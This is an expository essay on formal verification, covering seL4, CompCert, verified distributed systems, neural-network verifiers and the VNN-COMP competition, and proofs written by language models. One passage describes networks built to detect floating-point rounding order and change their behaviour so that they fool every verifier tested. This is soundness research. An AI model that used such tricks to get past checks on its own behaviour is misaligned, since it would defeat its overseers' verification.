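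According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs are now 1.3 million lines long, developers recheck them at every code change, and the kernel has not violated any proved property since 2009. This is the project's own account, but it is what one would expect of a checked proof. The developers still test the kernel, partly because they only assume that some of its code is correct.

The assumption about hardware turned out to be the weakest. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two weaknesses in the way many processors save time by executing instructions before it is clear that they are needed. If they are not needed, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. A malicious program can infer other programs' secrets from these traces by timing its own memory accesses. The seL4 proofs cover what a program can read but not how long reading takes, so they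 do not rule out such leaks. The theorems about the kernel remain valid, but on an affected processor they do not guarantee confidentiality.

The best-known trial of seL4 took place in the mid-2010s on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave expert hackers access to the helicopter's software and invited them to break in. According to Brookings, a think tank, they tried repeatedly and never gained unauthorised control, although attackers with that kind of access almost always succeed. The helicopter also carried other software built with formal methods, so the hackers' failure is evidence about the whole design rather than seL4 alone, and it does not prove that no attack would succeed.

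### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can make a correct program misbehave. Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proof took about six person-years and 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), the theorem covers programs that CompCert compiles without reporting an error and that never do anything the C standard leaves undefined. For these programs, the assembly code, a readable form of the processor's instructions, has the same observable behaviour as the source.

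In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, each with exactly one correct result, and compiled every program with several compilers. If the compiled versions printed different results, at least one compiler was wrong. This method works without knowing the correct result in advance, as do the consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues later applied to language models.

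Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical devices. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. Many of the bugs were in the middle of the compiler, which rewrites a program to make it faster. This part accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

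Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the unproved part that reads the source program. They found none in the proved middle part. They also found that CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because the formal model of the processor omitted that limit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary code, rejected the instruction, so this error did no harm. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to some of the code that had failed, and about six years of computer time spent testing the new version revealed no wrong code.

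Part of CompCert's advantage may come from its simplicity, since it rewrites programs less aggressively than GCC or LLVM do. But despite that simplicity, CompCert's unproved code failed on some of the same test programs that its proved code processed.

The errors that others found later follow the same pattern. CompCert's proof ends at a data structure that represents the assembly code. Unproved code then expands some entries and prints the result as text. Monniaux and Boulmé list cases in which the printed instruction differed from the one in the data structure, and a mistake in copying blocks of memory that produced wrong code on four processor families.

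They also describe errors in the formal model of the processor. For some instructions, the model did not list every register (a storage slot inside the processor) that the instruction overwrites. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers, so the errors were probably harmless. But a developer could have added an optimisation that kept important values there, proved it correct in the model, and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code.

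*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome now uses CompCert to compile the safety software of nuclear power plants. Control engineers draw a diagram of blocks and connections, and a program turns the diagram into C. Framatome has not proved this generator correct. Instead, a second program that shares no code with the generator checks each result against the diagram before CompCert compiles it.

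Berard and Kreckel have also replaced most of the unproved expansion of memory copies, which had gone wrong on four kinds of processor, with a proved version. This and a small change to the generator made the code that routes input signals run 1.9 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet adopted the change in its product. Berard and Kreckel do not expect proof to replace tests of the complete control system, because CompCert will faithfully translate even a mistaken diagram.

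CompCert's developers released version 3.17 in February 2026 and announced in March that it had been qualified for a flight computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional airliners. This was the first time makers of critical avionics software could count the use of a proved compiler towards certification. Some 15 years earlier, Yang and colleagues had tried and failed to find errors in the proved part of CompCert.

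### The Paris Métro

Railways have relied on proved software for longer. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in October 1998, and its passengers' safety depends on such software. Its builders used the B method, in which engineers start from an abstract specification and refine it in proved steps until they can translate it directly into code. They proved about 28,000 conditions for some 86,000 lines of code, about ten times as much code as seL4. In 1999, when the line had been open for less than a year, they reported that neither testing nor service had revealed an error in the proved software. The proof covered only the software, so the brakes and sensors needed other kinds of assurance.

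### Three distributed systems

Large databases keep copies of their data on several servers, which have to agree even when a server crashes or a message is lost. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

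Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers had assumed that one read from the network always returns a client's whole request. When a read returned only part of a request, the server crashed. Chapar's developers had proved an algorithm for a reliable network but connected it to a real one that can drop or duplicate messages. As a result, a client could see a reply to a message but not the message itself.

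Three bugs were in the software around the verifier. In IronFleet, the program that ran the verifier could report a crash as a success, and would then accept any program, even one that contradicted its own specification.

The remaining two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once, so a repeated request to give a patient 1 mg of a drug could count twice. The code prevented this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they interpreted the proved property differently. In Chapar, an example program meant to check that a photo had arrived with the post announcing it mistakenly checked a condition that always held.

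Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols and found none. In four unproved systems, at least three of them widely used, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems have many more features and users. The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found also came from a deliberate search, whereas the 12 came from public bug reports. But these differences matter less for the protocols, because even a deliberate search by experts found no bugs in the proved ones.

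### A verified compression library

In the most recent case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip needs its other theorems, which cover the compression format.

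The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author deleted all the theorems and documentation before asking an AI agent to look for errors, so that the agent would not give up on finding that the code had been proved correct. For about 19 hours the agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that test software with automatically varied inputs. In about 106 million runs, they found no memory error in lean-zip's own code.

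They found two errors elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. This part used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a false size could make it request more memory than the computer had and crash.

The other error was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. For extremely large requests, a size calculation exceeded the largest number the machine could hold and started again from zero. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. Attackers can often exploit such errors to take over a program. This one affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared. The runtime is separate from the kernel that checks proofs, so the theorems about lean-zip were still correct, but they applied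 only to a program running on a runtime without errors.

### Where the errors were

The table sorts these failures among Kang and Kim's four places of remaining risk.

| Place | Failures |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Three errors in the tools around the verifiers of the distributed systems |
| Theory | None |
| Definitions | IronFleet's missing requirement, Chapar's check that always passed |
| Fit between model and world | Eleven errors in the distributed systems' connecting code; CompCert's errors in reading source code, printing instructions and describing processors; Lean's runtime; processors that leak secrets through timing |

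The crash in lean-zip's archive reader could go in either of the last two rows. The blog post treats it as a missing specification, but one could equally call it a gap between the model, which started with the compressed data, and the real program, which starts with a file.

Most of the errors came from a poor fit between the model and the world. They were mostly in code that programmers had written by hand next to the proved part, often on a wrong assumption about what the other part would deliver. The connecting code that Fonseca and colleagues blame was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. This makes the problem more manageable, because testers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for this code that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

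The count may exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because Fonseca and colleagues did not look for errors in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq, though they think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers have accidentally relied on one.

### Two readings of the record

Supporters of proof can point out that the proved parts were far more reliable than ordinary code. Testers looked for errors in CompCert's proved middle part, the protocols of the three distributed systems and lean-zip's compression code, and found none. Critics can reply that users depend on the whole system, and that the remaining errors were concentrated where one domain meets another. A hospital's server, for example, could still crash on receiving half a message even if its protocol had been proved correct.

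Both readings are accurate, and seL4 helps to reconcile them. The mistake about its interrupt chip also lay at a boundary, but the proof exposed it because Klein and colleagues had formalised both sides. Verdi's developers had formalised only the protocol, and assumed how the network connection would behave. So proof can establish agreement between domains, but only if they are in the same model.

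Engineers can extend a proof to cover more of the system, as the seL4 group, CompCert's developers, and Berard and Kreckel all did, but the extended proof still relies on something it doesn't cover. For seL4 this is the processor, whose manufacturer usually publishes no formal description of how long each instruction takes.

### What the proved systems have in common

The formally verified systems are small. Linux, a conventional kernel, has tens of millions of lines of code, several thousand times as many as seL4. At the same effort per line as seL4, verifying Linux would take tens of thousands of person-years, and probably more, because its parts depend on one another in more ways.

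Their specifications are also stable. The C standard changes only every few years, and the formats and protocols behind the other systems were public before anyone proved the code correct. Klein and colleagues changed their kernel's specification after finishing the first stage of the proof, adding a faster way for programs to reply to messages. The change let the kernel create and delete certain permissions on the fly, which broke many of the invariants they had relied on.

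Another common feature is discrete behaviour. A message arrives or does not, and a byte has one of 256 values, so engineers can state the correct result exactly. Even though software in a nuclear plant responds to measured temperatures and pressures, Berard and Kreckel's guarantees concern the translation of a diagram into code, not the reactor's physics. The infusion pump's safety, by contrast, also depends on continuous quantities such as flow and weight.

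Finally, the developers designed the systems to be verifiable. Klein and colleagues ran seL4 on a single processor core, kept interrupts mostly switched off inside the kernel and first wrote a prototype in a language that Isabelle can process. Rules for nuclear software forbid programming techniques that make a program's use of memory hard to predict. Such restrictions need not make a program slow. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles in an optimised version of seL4, compared with 206 in a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code for that step. However, the proof did not yet cover the optimised version.

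These features also limit what we can infer from the record about other software, since the developers chose systems that suited the method. Most programs have no statement of correct behaviour to prove. Yang and colleagues point out that this was true of the faulty optimisations in GCC and LLVM. The conditions for applying them safely had been written down imprecisely, if at all, so a verifier would have had nothing to check.

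## Why is it hard to prove things about a large neural network?

A trained neural network has few of the features that made it possible to verify seL4 and CompCert. It can have billions of parameters, which a training algorithm chose for accuracy rather than ease of proof. A proof has to cover a very large number of cases, and it is often hard to state what to prove because nobody has written down exactly what the network should do. In one way a network is simpler than an operating system. A single pass through it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps that always ends, so the undecidability of halting is not an obstacle.

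### A network with two units

To prove something about a network $f$, an engineer chooses a region $X$ of inputs and a set $S$ of safe outputs, and asks whether

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in S.$$

For the infusion pump, $X$ might contain every patient who weighs between 50 and 70 kg, and $S$ every rate up to 5 mL per hour, the limit for a 50 kg patient. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $S$. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

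Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

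Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum, $y$, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. It is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same $x$, and $y$ could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second.

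We can fix this by splitting on the sign of $x$. If $x$ is at least 0, the first unit returns $x$ and the second returns 0, so $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is at most 0, the first unit returns 0 and the second returns $-x$, so $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves that $y$ never exceeds 1.

Splitting works because a ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning 0. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, so ten units can have up to 1,024.

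### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

No known method avoids this growth in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as the satisfiability problem. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. Suppose a formula requires at least one of three facts to be true, and write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit is enough to compute

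$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if any of the facts is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for each of a formula's $m$ requirements and add up the results. The total can reach $m$ only if some combination of facts meets every requirement. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach $m$ would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly too. Katz and colleagues also add units that force each input to be close to 0 or 1, since a network's inputs can normally take any value in between.

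This result is about the hardest networks, and others may be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Developers therefore trained 45 networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five inputs describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, for example those with 10 to 20 units in one layer.

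Reluplex looks for a counterexample without going through all the combinations of unit states. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and at first allows units to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the states of all the others.

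Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead, and that one network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. For 41 networks, Reluplex proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These proofs took about 4.6 days in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks. It also found an input for which one network's advice did not match the original table. The developers had already seen signs of this error in simulations.

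### Better bounds and fewer splits

Today's best verifiers need fewer splits because they start from better bounds. Interval arithmetic records only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Linear bound propagation instead records two straight lines that the unit's output always lies between. If a unit's input $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

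for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the two-unit network, $l$ is −1 and $u$ is 1 for both units. The first unit is therefore at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second at most $(1-x)/2$. When we add these, $x$ cancels out and leaves $y \le 1$. The lines prove the claim without any splitting, because they keep track of how each unit depends on $x$.

Lines are not always enough. The network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

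never exceeds 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1. The upper line for the first unit is $0.75(x+1)$ and the lower line for the second is $\alpha(x-0.5)$. The best choice of $\alpha$ is 0.75, which gives a bound of 1.125. To prove that $y$ is at most 1.1, the verifier has to split. If $x$ is at least 0.5, both units are active and $y$ is exactly 1. If $x$ is at most 0.5, the second unit returns 0 and the first returns at most 1. One split is enough here, even though there are two units.

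Branch-and-bound applies this idea to larger networks. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region, and if the bound is too weak, it splits on one unit and computes a new bound for each part. It discards every part for which the bound proves the property and keeps splitting the rest. It stops when no parts are left, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. The leading verifiers also adjust slopes such as $\alpha$ automatically and use graphics processors to handle many parts at once.

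### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

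| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying messages to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying larger photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
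| Classifying small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much verifiers have improved. Three of them solved all 186 problems within 116 seconds each, whereas Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for one property. Much of their success depends on branch-and-bound. A deliberately simple verifier in the same competition, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits the problem, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

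Almost a third of the problems come from the set about chatbot messages, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters, and this raises the winner's overall score. Without that set, the winner solved 91% of the problems instead of 94%. Researchers, including some of the competitors, propose the problems and choose time limits that fit the competition, so the problems are not a random sample of what engineers might want to prove.

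How hard a proof is depends on more than the number of parameters. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner solved every problem about it. Some of those problems allow only one pixel of a photograph to change, which leaves most units in the same state and gives the verifier few cases to check. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but harder to verify. A transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and also uses exponentials, so fixing the states of its units does not turn it into a linear formula. The competition's transformers were also simplified. They had only two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

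A network's size affects how hard it is to prove things about it, even when the property to be proved stays the same. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. Two of them sort small photographs into ten classes, and the property is that no change of up to 2/255 in any colour value alters the answer. The wider network classified 85.4% of the test photographs correctly, and the narrower one 83.5%. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could confirm a correct and stable answer for only 60.3% of the photographs with the wider network, compared with 66.0% with the narrower. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph, it ran out of time on 14.3% of them with the wider network and 6.6% with the narrower.

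### Can we trust the verifier?

When a verifier reports that a property holds, it usually does not produce a formal proof that another program can check, so users have to trust the whole verifier, which is much larger than the kernel of a proof assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require checkable proofs.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One verifier gave 955, mostly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool.

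Under the rules, a claim that a property holds counts as correct unless another verifier finds a counterexample, so false claims are hard to detect. A verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the transformers, while the next best verifier proved 123. ACT may be better at this task, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Any errors on the transformer set would be unlikely to be found, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

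Some sets of problems test the verifiers themselves. One consists of 100 logical formulas turned into networks by a construction like the one in Katz and colleagues' proof. The designer knows which formulas are satisfiable, and so knows the right answer to every problem. Four verifiers solved all 100, but the simple one without splitting gave 14 wrong answers.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

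Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Most proofs treat a network's values as real numbers, but computers store numbers in a limited number of bits and round them. With real numbers, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 and (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 both equal 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the first gives 0 because 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded back to 16,777,216.

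Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ignoring rounding can make a verifier's results false. They found counterexamples to one verifier's result that an already trained network was robust. They also built networks that made a second verifier produce wrong results. Katz and colleagues had earlier acknowledged that Reluplex's results were not fully guaranteed because it used rounded numbers.

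Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that even a verifier that allows for rounding in its own calculations bounds the network's exact output, while the user gets a rounded one. The rounded output can depend on the order in which numbers are added, which can vary between computers and between runs. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and used them to fool every verifier they tested. A sum like the one above would be enough to trigger the change, since it gives 0 on one computer and 1 on another, and a large weight can magnify the difference.

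A developer is unlikely to create such a network by accident. For an ordinary network, engineers could prove a slightly stricter limit than they need, which would leave a margin for rounding errors. But they would have to show that the errors stay within that margin, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the rounded output take much more computation.

Because of rounding, contradictory answers could both count as correct in earlier competitions. The organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a tiny amount, so one verifier could prove a property and another refute it without either losing points. In 2026 they began to require that a counterexample's input lie exactly within the allowed region, and checked the output with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that answers very close to a limit may still change with different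 software.

### What should the proof say?

Engineers must be able to state what they want to prove before even a faster verifier can help them. For ACAS Xu this was fairly easy, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Even so, one of Katz and colleagues' ten properties turned out to be a poor choice. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 networks, but these did not lead to a correction, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable.

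For images, most proofs are about local robustness. A classifier $f$ is locally robust at an image $x$ if

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x),$$

which means that no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each colour value changes the answer. This is easy to write down, but it only covers images that are almost identical to one we already have. It does not even require the answer for $x$ to be right.

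A carmaker would like to prove that its network recognises a pedestrian in every image that contains one. Stating this formally requires a definition of which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. There is no accepted definition, just as there is no formula for the infusion rate a particular patient needs.

The competition's problems show how far a provable property can be from a useful one. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems in a set about a robot's indoor camera, but the camera in these problems moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a second neural network generates the distorted images that the first must classify, so the proof is relevant to real distortions only to the extent that the second network reproduces them accurately.

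The problems about chatbot messages concern safety more directly. One of the two networks has to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers reworded each message in several ways, converted each version into a point with 30 coordinates, and took the smallest box containing those points. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winner found a misclassified point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although the designers had trained the networks to satisfy this property. However, a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, which the proof does not cover.

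For language models, even robustness to rewording has no complete formal definition. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this an open problem, because no mathematical model adequately describes changes to a text that preserve its meaning. Honesty is even harder to define. A formal definition would have to specify both what the model writes and what it believes, and there is no accepted way to read a model's beliefs from its parameters.

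Agreement between answers is easier to state. Engineers can require a network's probabilities for a claim and its negation to sum to 1 for every patient without knowing either true probability. The proof must cover two runs at once, so the verifier analyzes two copies of the network together. This doubles the number of units and squares the number of possible combinations, from $2^n$ to $2^{2n}$. Katz and colleagues tried to use two copies to prove that similar inputs always lead to similar outputs, but succeeded only for small networks.

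The 2026 competition introduced a format that can express properties of several runs or several networks. One new set contains 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that a change of input in one direction never moves the output in the wrong direction. Four verifiers found a counterexample in all 50 cases. So verifiers can test some kinds of coherence in small networks and show which inputs conflict when it fails.

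### Proofs about transformers

Some researchers try to shorten proofs by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for small transformers that read a short list of numbers and return the largest.

Suppose we want to prove that a transformer's accuracy at finding the largest number in a list is at least some value. If the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, a computer can try all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. This proof is valid but long. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the network works. For example, researchers may believe that the transformer gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it. A program can then check for each pair of numbers that the larger one gets enough extra attention, which takes at most 4,096 comparisons,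 and check for each number that the copying works. Where the explanation does not account for some detail of the network, the program assumes the worst case. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then be weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for judging explanations as well as networks.

In these experiments, a better understanding of the transformers led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the many small, irregular effects in a trained network that no explanation covers. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and each can shift the output by up to 0.01. If they are independent and as likely to push up as down, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which gives a total of 10. The more such effects a network has, the weaker the guarantee becomes. One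 proposed remedy is to estimate the typical case instead, but that would not guarantee anything about the worst case.

The transformers in this study were far simpler than a language model. They had one layer and only the attention mechanism, without the other components that language models use between attention steps. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 items, which is too many to test them all.

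Other approaches are also at an early stage. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is an attempt to relate transformers to automata, simple abstract machines that theorists understand much better. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has the more modest goal of guaranteeing an upper limit on the probability that a model produces a harmful answer. According to the paper, earlier methods for rare behaviour give only estimates, with no guarantee of accuracy.

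Proofs like these are still far from covering current language models. GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model that did best in Andrews and Sarkar's coherence test, has about 120 billion parameters, almost 900 times as many as VGG16 and more than a million times as many as the transformers in the competition's image set. The image proofs also cover only one pass through a network and small changes to one picture, while a language model makes a new pass for every word or word fragment it writes, and each pass depends on what it has already written. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* still predicts that researchers will be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters, because methods that calculate with ranges and other sets of values are improving. Such proofs would be limited to properties that somebody had managed to define.

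## Has AI made proof cheap enough for ordinary software?

It is hard to prove things about large neural networks, but some of them have become good at writing proofs about other programs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years, as with seL4 and CompCert. AI seems to have removed most of that work for simple properties such as "this program never crashes". For more specific properties, somebody still has to decide what the program should do and state it exactly, and AI has helped much less with that.

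### The model proposes and the kernel checks

Kang and Kim study systems in which a language model suggests proofs and a verifier checks them. Engineers now build such systems using the kernel of a proof assistant as the verifier. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. Language models often write arguments that look right but are wrong. A sound kernel rejects these, so the engineer does not have to trust the model.

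Suppose that only 1% of a model's attempts at some proof are correct, independently of one another. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007.$$

The engineer will almost certainly have a valid proof by then, and the kernel will have rejected every invalid one. A network that suggests infusion rates has no such check, so if 1% of its suggestions are wrong, the nurse receives them along with the correct ones.

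The kernel also lets the model build a proof one piece at a time. Suppose a proof consists of 20 smaller results, called lemmas, and the model proves each correctly half the time. It will get all 20 right in about one attempt in a million. If the kernel checks each lemma separately, the model needs two attempts per lemma on average, or about 40 in total.

Baldur, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, was an early system of this kind. It wrote whole proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle and used the error messages to correct them. Together with another tool, Thor, it proved nearly 66% of its test theorems, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024). *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal-methods company Galois, describes how Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, later surprised a Galois specialist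 by completing many complex proof steps alone. The specialist still had to act as its "project manager" and guide it through the whole proof.

### From tests to theorems

For the 123 libraries, Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs. They started from fuzz tests that programmers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance as a file to decompress. Fuzzers run this code on many inputs, as they did with lean-zip.

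Such a test is almost a specification already. It checks that the program survives the inputs the fuzzer happened to try, and Claude turned it into a claim about all inputs up to a fixed size. That size is 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). If $|x|$ is the length of the input $x$, the claim is

$$\forall x\;\big(|x| < 64 \text{ MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathsf{Safe}(x)\big).$$

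$\mathsf{Safe}(x)$ means that the program exits normally on $x$, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The proofs cover 239 entry points. They concern the compiled code, so, as with seL4, nobody has to trust the compiler. Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, checked them. The total length reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) averages about 750,000 lines per entry point. The proofs for all of seL4 are less than twice that length. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, though, since a model is under little pressure to keep its proofs short.

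Along the way, Claude found bugs that fuzzers had missed for years. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, puts their number in the hundreds. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. In another, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its allotted memory. A third depended on the order in which a program used its open files. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

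The guarantee applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V, one family of processors, that run as a single thread in a simplified model of Linux. The same library compiled for an Intel chip uses different instructions, which these proofs do not cover. The property is also weak. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, and an infusion pump that never crashes can still deliver an overdose.

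Rocq checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, and anyone who has the files can rerun the check. This reduces the usual need for caution when a company, here Anthropic, describes the success of its own product. Anyone rerunning the check would still have to read the 239 specifications to know what Claude had proved.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics shows how far the method can go when people have already agreed on what to prove. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been open for at least a decade (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). In September it announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning that a solution can develop a singularity. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean had checked this result too, though mathematicians were still examining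 it. OpenAI later published the proof and its Lean version. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, these narrow the claim in ways the announcement had not. The Lean check applies only to the theorem as stated in the files, not to other descriptions of it.

Some of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October have no formal proof. Like any new mathematical paper, these may contain errors until somebody checks them.

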